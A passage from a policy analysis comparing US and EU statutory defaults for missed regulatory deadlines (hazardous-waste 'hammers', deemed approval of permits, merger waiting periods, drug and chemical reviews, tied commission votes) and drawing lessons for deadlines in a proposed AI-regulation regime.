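Congress also made mistakes. Mugdan and Adler point out that its detailed provisions for small producers relaxed the rules for some of them. EPA's old regulations required certain businesses to ship their waste within about four months or meet the requirements for a storage facility. The new law gave the same businesses six months, or nine if they had to send the waste more than 200 miles. This supports Sylvester's worry about defaults that legislators write themselves. The land disposal ban avoided the problem because it contained almost no technical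 detail.

### Waste that nobody could lawfully treat

Nuclear power plants, hospitals, universities and research laboratories produce some waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous. When the ban began to apply to this mixed waste, much of it had no adequate treatment method and there was very little disposal capacity. The producers kept it in storage, which the 1984 amendments also prohibited.

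EPA acknowledged in August 1991 that these producers might find it impossible to comply. It still considered them in violation, but said it would give low priority to enforcement against those who stored their waste responsibly. That policy was due to expire at the end of 1993. Three utility associations and 73 power companies sued, arguing that Congress could not have meant to demand the impossible. Even closing every plant would not have brought the companies into compliance, since the existing waste would still have been in storage.

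In June 1993 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the waste producers. Jonesi (1993) circulated the opinion to EPA's enforcement staff in *Favorable Decision Upholding Radioactive/Hazardous "Mixed Waste" Storage Civil Enforcement Policy*. Judge Buckley held that the statute allowed no other reading. Congress had intended "draconian incentives" to make industry develop treatment technology, and indefinite storage would have weakened them. Congress had also addressed capacity shortages directly, by allowing postponements of limited length. Buckley acknowledged that the producers had "no choice but to violate the law," and told them to seek relief from Congress.

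Buckley also suggested judging the law as things stood in 1986, when it became clear that the statute covered mixed waste. With enough money, industry might have developed the treatment by 1993. That is a fair defense of a ban announced years ahead, but it did little for a hospital that could not have developed the technology alone. EPA's promise of leniency gave only partial protection because it did not bind states or private citizens, who could bring their own enforcement suits.

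A ban can remain law after there is no longer a realistic way to comply with it, and officials may respond by not enforcing it. The regulator then decides informally who may ignore the ban, which is roughly the discretion Congress had tried to take away.

### The clause that closed facilities

People sometimes confuse the hammers with another provision of the 1984 amendments, which had a much more visible effect. Existing land disposal sites were operating under "interim status," a temporary permission that lasted until EPA decided on their permits. Congress ended that permission on November 8, 1985, for every site whose owner had not both applied for a final permit and certified that the site met the rules on groundwater monitoring and financial responsibility.

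GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) found that 543 of 1,538 land disposal facilities certified and 995 did not. Almost two thirds of the country's sites therefore lost the right to operate on one day because their owners had failed to certify. EPA had not missed a deadline, and the government didn't have to decide anything first.

Enforcement was less automatic. Of the 133 uncertified facilities GAO reviewed, EPA had found 23 still operating after the cutoff. EPA had reached decisions on 64 certifications and considered 12 of them invalid. It chose not to seek closure in some other doubtful cases, such as those where the violations were minor or officials had wrongly told the owner that the site complied. GAO drew these samples from three EPA regions it picked by judgment, and warned that they did not represent the country.

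Proper closure, which includes covering the waste and decontaminating equipment, took far longer. EPA's rules allowed about a year, but by September 1986 only 2 of 458 closing facilities in the three regions had finished. Officials said they were short of staff and gave priority to permits for sites that wanted to stay open, because those had statutory deadlines. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1991) counted 337 completed closures among 1,128 facilities due to close by February 1991. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1992) reported that more than 800 facilities should have closed in 1985 and that 257 of them had done so by October 1991. The totals differ, and GAO had noted in 1987 that EPA's closure data were inconsistent.

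This clause is a useful model for the duties an AI law places on developers. A statute could end a developer's permission to run a system if the developer failed to file its test results by a certain date, and no official would have to judge the system's abilities. Someone would still have to check that filed results were honest and that developers who lost permission had switched their systems off.

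### Draft food-label rules that became final

According to Sylvester, the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 12 months to propose certain rules on food labels and health claims, and another 12 to finalize them. If the FDA missed the second deadline, its proposed rules would become final.

If a draft written by experts takes effect automatically when the deadline passes, legislators do not have to write the technical rules themselves. Opponents inside the government also cannot block the rules by delaying or refusing to agree.

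In November 1992, FDA's proposed food-labeling rules automatically became final by law because the agency had missed its deadline to issue final rules. FDA had published the proposals a year earlier, but its parent department and the Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat labels, disagreed about how labels should present fat and other nutrients. President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute in December, and FDA issued its own final rules in January 1993, before any company had to change a label to match the proposals. The default rules lasted about two months and did no apparent damage, because FDA kept the power to replace them.

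The design works only if the agency publishes a proposal, because otherwise there is no draft to become final. Sylvester's concern about rushed rules applies to the first deadline, since a weak proposal could become law. An agency that likes its proposal might also let the second deadline pass on purpose to avoid changing it in response to public comments. A legislature could reduce that risk by making the draft expire after a year or two.

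### Air pollution limits set plant by plant

Also in 1990, Congress told EPA to set standards for nearly 200 toxic air pollutants, one category of factory or plant at a time. A standard for existing plants had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants in the category. *Sierra Club v. Jackson*, a 2013 note in the *Vermont Law Review*, explains that EPA had until November 15, 2000, to finish. The note also describes how demanding the work was for industrial boilers, since there were thousands of them and no two were alike.

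Under Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act, if EPA was 18 months late with the emission standard for a category of plants, every large plant in that category had to apply for a permit. The permit writer, usually a state agency, then had to set limits for the plant equivalent to those a timely national standard would have imposed. Existing plants had up to three years to comply after receiving the permit.

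The main test came on May 15, 2002, when EPA still owed standards for many categories. EPA had already eased the requirement by splitting the application into two parts. Companies filed a short first part that month and had two more years to file the detailed second part. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the arrangement, and after a settlement EPA replaced the two-year period in 2003 with earlier deadlines tied to a new timetable for the missing standards. It then issued most of those standards before permit writers had to set many limits of their own. The clause seems to have worked mainly as a threat, because companies and state agencies both wanted to avoid thousands of separate calculations.

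The clause worked less well when a court struck down a standard that EPA had issued, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2007 with the 2004 boiler standards. Section 112(j) applied where EPA had failed to issue a standard, so it was unclear whether it covered one that a court had struck down. EPA issued new boiler rules only in March 2011, under a court order, and announced at once that it would reconsider them. A default clause should therefore cover decisions that a court later sets aside, or a developer could have neither a valid decision nor a default.

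Transferring the work to permit writers also helps only if they can do it. A state official with one boiler application would have had to estimate how the best 12 percent of boilers in the country performed, which EPA had struggled to establish. Every state did at least have experienced air pollution permit offices. If an AI law designated a single body, no other offices could take over the work, and the body that had failed to write general tests would probably have to design a separate test for each system.

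### Why the waste hammers worked, and whether an AI hammer would

The land disposal bans could take effect without a decision by EPA because Congress could identify the wastes by their numbers on an existing list or by the milligrams of lead in a liter. A capability line has no such measurement yet, so a clause that banned "all systems above the line" until the regulator wrote its tests would leave developers guessing which systems it covered. A hold on one system can avoid this problem if it starts when the developer files a notice, because it then applies to a named system, whether or not that system has crossed the line. However, such a hold does not cover systems whose developers should have filed a notice but didn't.

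The bans also gave companies a reason to want EPA to act. Before 1984, a company that preferred cheap landfills benefited from delay. Afterward, it needed a treatment standard before the ban took effect, and Rosbe and Gulley expected industry to press EPA for reasonable ones. A hold on an AI system would give its developer the same reason to want a prompt decision. The pressure would be weaker, though, because a general ban threatens a whole industry, while a developer's competitors may welcome a hold on its system. The developer would also care more about getting a favorable decision than a correct one.

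EPA could ask which treatments worked instead of what was safe because it had known technologies to copy, such as incineration. AI evaluators have no treatment that reliably makes a dangerous system harmless. A regulator facing an automatic restriction might similarly check whether the developer had installed a fixed list of safeguards instead of whether the system had crossed the line. That could be a sensible fallback, but the legislature should choose it openly, because it is a different test from the one in the statute.

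Companies had between two and five and a half years of warning before the land disposal bans, which gave them time to arrange treatment. A 90-day review gives an AI developer almost no time to change a system it has already built. But the developer can always obey a hold by leaving the model switched off, at a commercial cost, whereas the hospital with a drum of mixed waste had nowhere lawful to put it. Checking compliance would be harder than in 1985, because inspectors can see trucks arriving at a landfill but would need access to a company's computers to detect internal use of a model.

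The main difference between the waste hammers and a deadline for judging an AI system is that the hammers applied when general rules were late. EPA had a fixed list of substances and five dates, and once it had set a standard for a waste, the standard applied to every later shipment. A body that judges AI systems one at a time never finishes, because each new system brings another deadline. The closest parallel in the 1984 amendments was the six-month deadline for newly listed wastes, and Congress attached no hammer to it. The success of the five scheduled rules is therefore good evidence about how a hammer affects rulemaking deadlines, but much weaker evidence about how it affects deadlines for individual cases.

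The tests for the capability line are therefore the most natural place to copy these laws. A legislature could give the designated body a year to propose tests and another year to complete them. If the body missed the second deadline, the proposed tests would take effect. The legislature would need a separate default in case the body proposed nothing, such as a temporary requirement that developers who use more than a stated amount of training computation notify the government and use specified safeguards. The body could replace either default at any time, as FDA did with its food-label drafts.

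## Automatic clearance and deemed approval

The 1984 waste bans put the risk of EPA's delay on companies. Many other laws put it on the public by letting the applicant go ahead when the agency is late. Building permits and business licenses often use deemed approval, which grants the permit or license once the deadline passes. US merger law uses automatic clearance, which only ends the waiting period. Congress also once used automatic clearance for new drugs and new chemicals, but later reversed it for both.

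### Building permits in California

The California legislature passed the Permit Streamlining Act in 1977 to speed up decisions on development projects. After a builder files an application, the local agency has 30 days to say whether it is complete. If the agency doesn't answer, the application counts as complete. If the agency then finds the project exempt from environmental review, it generally has 60 days to approve or reject it. If it does neither, the application is approved automatically, which lawyers call approval by operation of law. Under the text in force in January 2026, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, "the failure to act shall be deemed approval of the permit application."

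The original act did not require anyone to notify the neighbors, and the California Courts of Appeal's *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006) describes two court cases that resulted. In 1986 the city of Ojai, which had failed to act on a developer's applications, argued that automatic approval was unconstitutional because the neighbors had received no notice or hearing. An appeals court refused to let the city rely on its own failure to notify them. Three years later another court held that the act was unconstitutional where it led to approvals without notice and a hearing for affected landowners.

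By then the legislature had amended the act so that, from 1987, a permit counted as approved only if the public had received the notice the law required. Applicants who didn't trust the agency to give that notice could send it themselves, and the agency then had 60 more days to decide.

Thomas Mahon lost his case because of this requirement. In February 1999 he applied to build houses on two adjacent lots in Montara. County staff conditionally approved both designs, then withdrew the approvals because nobody had mailed notices to the neighbors. Once the county mailed them, neighbors objected that the houses were too large. Staff approved one house again, the neighbors appealed, and in August 2001 the county's Board of Supervisors sent the case back for a redesign. Mahon submitted revised plans in July 2002. According to the California Planning & Development Report, apparently nothing happened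 until early 2004. His lawyer then told the county that it had missed its deadline and that the permits had been valid since 2001 or 2002.

Nobody disputed that the county was late. But its notices had only described the houses and had not warned that the permits would take effect automatically if the county did nothing. The court ruled that this was not enough. Mahon objected that agencies could now defeat the act by leaving out the warning. The court replied that he could have sent a notice with the warning himself, and that this was a small burden in return for an automatic permit.

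Mahon's case shows a practical weakness of deemed approval: it produces no document. For at least two years nobody had claimed that the houses might already be legal, and it took a lawsuit to settle the question. If an AI law used this default, customers and inspectors would need a way to check whether a system had a permit, such as a public register of missed deadlines.

Deemed approval also normally grants what the applicant asked for, and an agency that misses its deadline loses the chance to attach conditions. County staff had attached conditions each time they approved one of Mahon's designs. For an AI system, the lost conditions might be the ones that matter most, such as outside monitoring or a limit on internal use.

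The California Legislature's *AB-130 Housing* (2025) removed the notice requirement. The law firm Cox Castle, in *Reducing Red Tape*, calls the old notice process cumbersome. It explains that deemed approval now also covers projects that officials approve by checking them against fixed standards, and that the deadline for these projects is 60 days after a complete application.

The same law gave local governments only 30 days to decide on certain housing projects that it exempted from environmental review. That period began when consultation with Native American tribes ended. Holland & Knight's *California's 2026 Housing Laws* (2025) points out that a local government might therefore have had to decide before it finished checking whether a project met its standards. The legislature corrected the deadline later that year.

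The deemed-approval clause now reads much as it did in 1977, so neighbors may be able to revive the constitutional objection. Other laws still require public notice of many projects, and an applicant can sue to make the agency give that notice. The objection is also weaker where officials only check a project against fixed standards, because the right to a hearing applies to decisions that involve judgment. Deciding whether an AI system has crossed a capability line involves a great deal of judgment and could affect far more people than the neighbors of a house.

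### Exceptions in Minnesota and the European Union

Minnesota applies deemed approval to state licenses in general but exempts many of the riskier ones. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *15.992 Time Limitation* (2017), a license counts as granted if the agency doesn't decide within 60 days of a completed application. The rule doesn't apply if the application requires a public hearing or an environmental impact statement, so it largely avoids the conflict that troubled the California courts. Boards that meet only periodically get 60 days from their first meeting after the application arrives, but they can still fail to act in time, for instance because of a tied vote.

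An agency can also extend its deadline by writing to the applicant. It may do so to comply with state or federal requirements or to protect the public from "serious and significant harm," and the letter must state the reason and how much longer the agency needs. The statute sets no maximum extension, and courts cannot review the decision to extend. An agency can therefore always avoid a deemed approval in a dangerous case, as long as its officials send the letter.

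After a deemed approval, a Minnesota agency may still suspend, limit or revoke the license if the holder fails to comply with the law. That power would be too narrow for AI, because a developer might follow every rule and still have a system that turns out to be dangerous. The regulator would also need the power to revoke an approval based on what it later learns about the system.

The European Union has a similar rule for businesses that need a permit to provide a service. Under Article 13 of its 2006 Services Directive, national authorities must publish in advance how long they will take to decide. They may extend the period once, for a limited time, if they give reasons. If they don't respond in time, the business has its authorization. However, a member country may choose a different default when "overriding reasons relating to the public interest" justify it, including the legitimate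 interests of third parties. These reasons also include public safety, public health and environmental protection. The directive does not cover some sectors, including healthcare and financial services.

Minnesota and the EU both favor deemed approval for ordinary licenses but make exceptions when a mistake could seriously hurt other people. A system that might help a novice make a biological weapon would easily fit either exception. These laws are therefore poor precedents for giving such a system a permit by default, although they might suit minor decisions under an AI law, such as approving a small change to a system that has already passed.

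### Waiting periods for mergers

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the merger. An agency that needs longer can demand more information before the 30 days are up. This demand, called a second request, extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. If the government still wants to stop the merger, it must go to court.

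This arrangement works for sorting cases. The agencies make second requests for only a few percent of the mergers reported to them, and most of the others go ahead without a written decision. Automatic clearance makes sense when most filings are harmless and a quick look can pick out the rest. It would make less sense for AI systems that had already come close enough to a capability line to need a full review.

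The end of the waiting period does not give the companies immunity, because under the act an agency's failure to act does not bar a later case against the merger. In August 2021, when the FTC had more filings than it could investigate in time, it began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation was still open and that they would complete their mergers at their own risk. A company with a deemed approval could have cited its permit in reply.

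Suing to undo a merger is much harder than stopping it in advance, which is why Congress created the waiting period. In 1957 the government sued over the El Paso Natural Gas Company's purchase of a rival pipeline company. It won in the Supreme Court in 1964, but El Paso did not give up the pipeline until 1974. The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead, then sued in 2020 to undo it. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Facebook, now called Meta, because the FTC had not proved that the company still held a monopoly.

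After a merger, a court can at least order the company to sell what it bought, but nobody can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The power to act later is therefore less useful for AI than for mergers, unless the law keeps some restrictions in place after the hold ends.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The Act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA acted first. The agency could postpone that date up to 180 days after filing.

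In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was thin, and in November, shortly before the 60 days ran out, she told the company that its application was incomplete. The 60 days started again when Merrell sent more data, and Kelsey repeatedly found the new versions incomplete while the company pressed her and her superiors for a decision.

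Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and began asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. A German doctor linked it to severe birth defects that November, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States.

When Kelsey first stopped the clock on Merrell's thalidomide application, she did not know about the birth defects. That evidence appeared about fourteen months after Merrell applied, and even the longest postponement the law allowed would have ended six months after the application. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. A less persistent reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. A legislature that limits the power to declare applications incomplete, so that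 slow agencies can't abuse it, also limits reviewers who would use it as Kelsey did.

The hold also covered only sales, not experiments. Merrell gave doctors more than two million tablets for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 Americans took the drug. Similarly, a hold that covers only the release of an AI system would not cover experiments with it.

In October 1962 Congress reversed the default, and since then a company has had to wait for the FDA to approve a new drug before selling it. The FDA still had a 180-day deadline, but missing it no longer cleared the drug automatically. Congress also required companies to prove that new drugs worked, which meant larger trials and longer reviews.

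Critics later blamed the 1962 law for a "drug lag," in which Europeans got useful medicines years before Americans did. It's hard to say how much of the lag came from the new default, because the requirement to prove effectiveness arrived at the same time. Researchers have since used drug reviews to study how deadlines affect the quality of decisions.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

Congress made the same change for new chemicals in 2016, replacing automatic clearance with a required EPA finding, and the results are easier to measure. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 new-chemical notices from 1979 until the change. Over that time EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, which are negotiated restrictions, and companies withdrew 2,082 notices when EPA was about to act.

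EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that the agency made a risk determination for only about 20 percent of submissions in those years. EPA dropped the other 80 percent from further review and let the chemicals go to market. Freedhoff (2026), who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D* that staff had sometimes taken a quick look and felt confident that a chemical was safe. At other times, the 90 days ran out before they knew enough to be sure. Automatic clearance treated both groups alike, so nobody could tell afterward which chemicals EPA had judged safe.

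EPA says that having to decide about every new chemical increased its workload about fivefold, while its funding stayed roughly level for six years. Congress apparently didn't expect such a large change. Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the amendments as a Senate aide, recalled that EPA had told Congress the amendments would only put its existing practice into law. Some of the staff who reviewed chemicals were shocked when they read the final version.

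The following figures come from GAO. The last column shows EPA's reviews of microbes, such as genetically engineered bacteria, under the same law and deadline.

| Year | Chemical reviews completed | Took 90 days or less | Took more than 180 days | Microbe reviews that took 90 days or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from June 22) | 38 | 66% | 5% | 62% |
| 2017 | 322 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 207 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
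| 2019 | 292 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 237 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 85 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022 (to May 16) | 20 | 0% | 90% | 65% |

The chemical reviews slowed almost immediately. The microbe reviews mostly stayed on time under the same default, which suggests that requiring a decision doesn't by itself make an agency late. EPA completed only 13 to 40 microbe reviews in each full year, compared with hundreds of chemical reviews in most years. A body that judged a few dozen AI systems a year might also stay on time, if it had enough qualified staff and its tests were as well established as those for microbes.

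EPA could lawfully extend a review by up to 90 days for good cause if it published its reasons, and a company could challenge the extension in court. According to GAO, EPA had used this power only once since 2016, because of a government shutdown. In other cases where it needed more time, it missed the deadline without extending it. Apart from refunding a fee, EPA lost nothing by being late, so it had little reason to justify an extension in public.

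The backlog has persisted. On April 1, 2025, EPA had 427 notices under review, of which 136 were waiting for information or a signature from the company. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) lists 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports 571 cases on June 1, down from 584 in January. That total seems to include exemption applications, such as those for chemicals made in small quantities.

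EPA has also been finishing fewer cases. Bergeson & Campbell, a chemicals law firm, reports 135 in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before. The firm sees a hopeful sign in the 18 cases that EPA both received and decided in 2025, which took less than six months on average. But none of those cases could have taken more than a year, so their average is a poor guide to how long most new applicants will wait.

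### The costs of waiting and of not waiting

The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, argues that delay leaves factories idle after companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. It also says companies move research and product launches to countries with more predictable reviews. GAO partly agrees with the industry, saying that slow reviews may keep out new chemicals that could replace more dangerous ones already in use.

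Companies filed 589 notices of new chemicals with EPA in fiscal year 2015 and 167 in fiscal year 2024. Slow reviews probably discouraged some applicants, but the largest drop, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal year 2019, just as EPA introduced a new fee schedule. We can't tell from these figures how much of the decline was due to slow reviews and how much to the fees.

EPA's decisions give each side something to use. From June 2016 to April 2025, the agency completed 2,267 reviews of chemicals, microbes and significant new uses:

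- It allowed 777 without restrictions.
- It allowed 1,001 with restrictions.
- It kept 23 off the market, either outright or until the company supplied more information. A federal appeals court later threw out nine of these orders.
- Companies withdrew the other 466.

Industry can point out that EPA almost never refused a chemical, so most of the delays held up products it was going to allow anyway. Supporters of the 2016 law can answer that more than half of EPA's decisions imposed restrictions. Under the old default, many of those chemicals would probably have gone on sale without restrictions.

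The restrictions are weaker evidence if some of them were unnecessary. Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell who testified for an industry coalition, argued that the 2016 law's vague terms lead EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, even some that are safe enough for EPA's own list of safer ingredients. He also denied that missing data caused the delays. If he is right, more staff would help less than a clearer legal standard. Freedhoff put more weight on EPA's lack of resources, saying it was why four administrations had struggled with the backlog.

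Freedhoff argued that earlier reviews might have prevented some of the damage from toxic chemicals, including contaminated waste sites and lead poisoning. Lead is a poor example, because people were using it long before 1976 and a review of new chemicals would not have stopped its use. A better reason for the change is that review deadlines passed for chemicals EPA didn't understand, although this shows only that EPA took a risk, not how much harm resulted. Thalidomide is much stronger evidence for waiting, because other countries sold the drug and the harm was plain.

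For AI, the chemical backlog is at least a warning against changing a default without funding the extra decisions this requires. A chemical may still be worth selling after a year's wait, but AI systems become outdated so quickly that holding them until a backlogged regulator decides would in practice ban them.

### Proposals to change the default again

Republicans in both houses of Congress proposed changes to new-chemical reviews early in 2026. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have kept new chemicals off the market until EPA decided. If EPA missed the deadline, its head would have had to explain why personally in writing. The draft would also have let a company request an exemption if another developed country had already approved the chemical for the same use. EPA would then have presumed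 the use was safe unless it had evidence to the contrary. An AI regulator could rely on a foreign decision in the same way if it trusted the other country's tests.

The draft from the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works was more ambitious. The committee's *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"* describes four tiers of review, which would separate familiar chemicals from novel ones. Companies could also get a faster review by paying accredited outside assessors to check a chemical before EPA saw it. A separate "stewardship pathway" would limit EPA's assessment to a chemical's intended uses if the manufacturer did a safety assessment first and accepted enforceable obligations.

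Experts disagreed about what the Senate draft would do if EPA was late, which the draft could have settled in one sentence. Freedhoff told the committee that the draft didn't make clear whether a chemical could go on sale when the review period expired. The draft also barred EPA from citing its own delays as a reason to ask for more time, even if it had lost staff. If the draft meant to end reviews automatically, she said, it would bring back the less protective system from before 2016. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, had a similar concern. But Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) found that a chemical couldn't go on sale until EPA finished reviewing it, except through the stewardship pathway.

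Neither draft became law. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached. Congress extended EPA's power to collect fees, which help pay for the reviews, only until December 11, 2026. After Democrats won both houses, Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes to the law.

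## Tied votes, missing members and closed agencies

EPA usually missed its deadlines because it had not finished the work. A commission or panel can finish the work and still fail to decide, because its members split evenly or too few are available to make a quorum, the minimum number who must take part. Any agency can also run out of money and close. The default outcome then takes effect, just as it would if no review had begun.

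### Verizon's broadband petition

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can excuse telephone companies from some of its rules. If it does not deny a company's request within a year, or about 15 months with an extension, the request is granted by law. Verizon asked the FCC to stop applying several rules to its broadband services. When time ran out in March 2006, one of the FCC's five seats was vacant, and the other four commissioners had split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted part of the request and denied the rest. The FCC then announced in a press release that Verizon's petition had been granted by law. Verizon got everything it had asked for, including relief that the two commissioners who voted for the draft would have denied.

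Sprint Nextel, other competitors and New Jersey's advocate for utility customers sued, arguing that the petition had failed because a tie normally leaves things as they are. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), Judge Randolph agreed that a tied vote is not a decision, but this helped Verizon because the statute granted any petition that the FCC "does not deny." Congress had therefore granted the petition, so there was no agency action for a court to review.

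The challengers also asked the court to at least review the reasons given by the two commissioners who had voted for the draft. Randolph refused, because those two did not speak for the FCC and had not wanted a full grant. The challengers warned that the FCC could now avoid review of any petition it favored by not acting. Randolph replied that Congress had chosen this system and that nothing suggested bad faith. He conceded that courts would lose their power to review what may be "the hardest cases," those that divide the commissioners evenly. According to the Benton Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*, Representatives John Dingell and Ed Markey responded by calling for written opinions and an end to grants by inaction.

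### The New England power auction

Similarly, when a utility files a new wholesale electricity rate with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the rate takes effect after 60 days unless FERC orders otherwise. FERC has five seats and a quorum of three, so it can lawfully meet with four members and tie.

In February 2014 the operator of New England's grid held its yearly capacity auction, in which power companies promise to have supply available three years later. Too few bidders competed, so administrative rules set the price, and the region's cost for a year rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut objected that the result reflected market power. Two of FERC's four commissioners thought the evidence required FERC to examine the rates. The other two would have approved them, including the chair, who believed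 FERC had no authority to question an auction that had followed the approved procedure. With the vote tied, the rates took effect that September.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), Judge Brown followed *Sprint Nextel* and dismissed the challenge. She called the chair's view of FERC's authority "questionable at best," but said the court could not correct it and that any remedy had to come from Congress.

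Brown distinguished two statutes under which courts do review inaction. The Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from one party, so Congress must have expected ties. A tie can end a campaign finance complaint, but the law lets the complainant sue over a failure to act. The court then reviews the reasons given by the commissioners who voted to dismiss.

The other statute concerns casino agreements between states and Native American tribes. It treats an agreement as approved if the Secretary of the Interior does not act within 45 days, but "only to the extent" that the agreement complies with federal gaming law. The D.C. Circuit had read those words as creating an enforceable duty to reject unlawful agreements. Similarly, if a missed deadline cleared an AI system only to the extent that it met stated safety requirements, courts might still be able to review the clearance.

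Congress amended the electricity law in 2018. Under the U.S. Code, if a rate takes effect because FERC is tied 2–2 or lacks a quorum, courts can review the result as if FERC had issued an order accepting the rate. Each commissioner must also add a written explanation of their views to the record. The U.S. Senate's *Joint Staff Amendment* describes a bill whose title referred to "any inaction" by FERC, but the final law is narrower. It apparently does not apply if FERC has a quorum and lets the 60 days pass without a tied vote.

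### What a court reviews after a tie

The first test of the amendment came from PJM, which runs the grid for about 50 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. In 2019 FERC had voted 2–1 to make PJM apply minimum prices to bids from power plants that received state subsidies. PJM proposed a much narrower rule in July 2021. FERC's four commissioners split evenly, so the new rule replaced the old one in September, less than two years after the 2–1 vote.

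In *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023), companies that owned competing power plants argued that a tied commission has no reasons of its own. Courts strike down agency decisions that lack reasons, so the companies said the Third Circuit had to strike down this one. The judges rejected this argument because it would let anyone defeat a rate that took effect after a tie just by suing. Pennsylvania's and Ohio's utility regulators also asked the judges to decide for themselves whether the rate was fair, and the judges declined.

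The Third Circuit reviewed the tie as it would have reviewed a majority decision. It read all four commissioners' statements and asked whether those who supported the rate had given a reasoned explanation based on the evidence. The supporters' joint statement was 86 pages long, and the court upheld the rate.

Legal Planet's *Reviewing Agency Indecision* (2023) calls this approach a bit weird, since just as many commissioners had disagreed, but also the most sensible way to carry out Congress's instructions. Under this approach, the default decides which half of a divided commission the court defers to. If the electricity law had treated a tie as a rejection, a court would presumably have deferred to the two opponents. Similarly, if an AI panel tied and the default cleared the system, people challenging its release would have to show that the members who favored it had been unreasonable, which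 is hard to prove when the evidence is technical and experts disagree.

The judges saw no serious constitutional problem in letting two commissioners' views control, because two votes would also be a majority of a three-member quorum. They did not decide what happens without a quorum, when one commissioner's views might gain the force of law.

### A power plant approved after a vote to deny it

An application can also be approved by default when most of the members who voted opposed it. In Hawaii, the Board of Land and Natural Resources has six members and needs four votes to act. Under the law at the time, landowners could use conservation land as proposed if the board did not decide within 180 days. The Hawaii Electric Light Company applied in 1992 to expand a power plant at Keahole. After several extensions, the board voted 3–2 in April 1996 to deny the application, with one member not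 voting because of a conflict of interest. In *Hawaii Electric Light Co. v. Department of Land & Natural Resources* (2003), the Hawaii Supreme Court held that three votes were not a decision, so the company could expand the plant.

The sixth member had stepped aside because they owned shares in the company. This helped the company as much as a vote in its favor, which would have made the count 3–3 and led to the same result.

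The court recognized that under its way of counting, a board with too many empty seats could not act. But counting only the remaining members might let one or two people make decisions for the whole board.

In 1998, Hawaii extended automatic approval to most business and development permits. In November 1999, Kauai's planning commission considered another power plant with two of its seven members absent. Three members supported the plant and two opposed it, but approval needed four votes. A government lawyer advised that a 3–2 vote would approve the plant automatically, without conditions. One opponent switched sides so that the commission could at least attach conditions. The Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Permit Approvals* (2006) recounts both cases, calls automatic approval "poor public policy" and lets counties opt out.

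Rosen (2000), in *Hawaii's Automatic Permit Approval Law*, a study for the state legislature, found that courts in other states disagreed about tied votes. New York's courts treated a tie as inaction, which led to approval, while courts in Connecticut, New Jersey and Pennsylvania treated it as a denial. Rosen also describes a federal case about a proposed hotel and casino at Lake Tahoe, which the agency could approve or reject only with a majority of both California's and Nevada's members. All the Californians voted against the project, and the Nevadans supported it 3–2. The court held that the agency had taken no action, so the project went ahead even though most of the members who voted had opposed it. An AI panel that needed separate majorities from, say, government and industry members could fail in the same way.

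### Preparing for missing members

Hawaii added an exception for missing members in 2005. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Maximum time period for business or development-related permits, licenses, or approvals*, a delay does not lead to approval if the agency lacked a quorum at a regular meeting. The exception applies only once per application unless all the parties agree to another extension, so members cannot block a permit forever by missing meetings. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Permit Approvals* (2006) would have extended the exception to ties and votes that fell short of a majority, but the current law covers neither.

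A legislature can also make a quorum easier to reach. Rosen suggests appointing alternates, as Connecticut does for its local zoning boards. A bill in the Hawaii Legislature's *2026 Legislative Session Results* (2026) sets the quorum for the state's burial councils at a majority of filled seats, with a minimum of three. That prevents vacant seats from stopping the councils' work but doesn't help when appointed members stay away.

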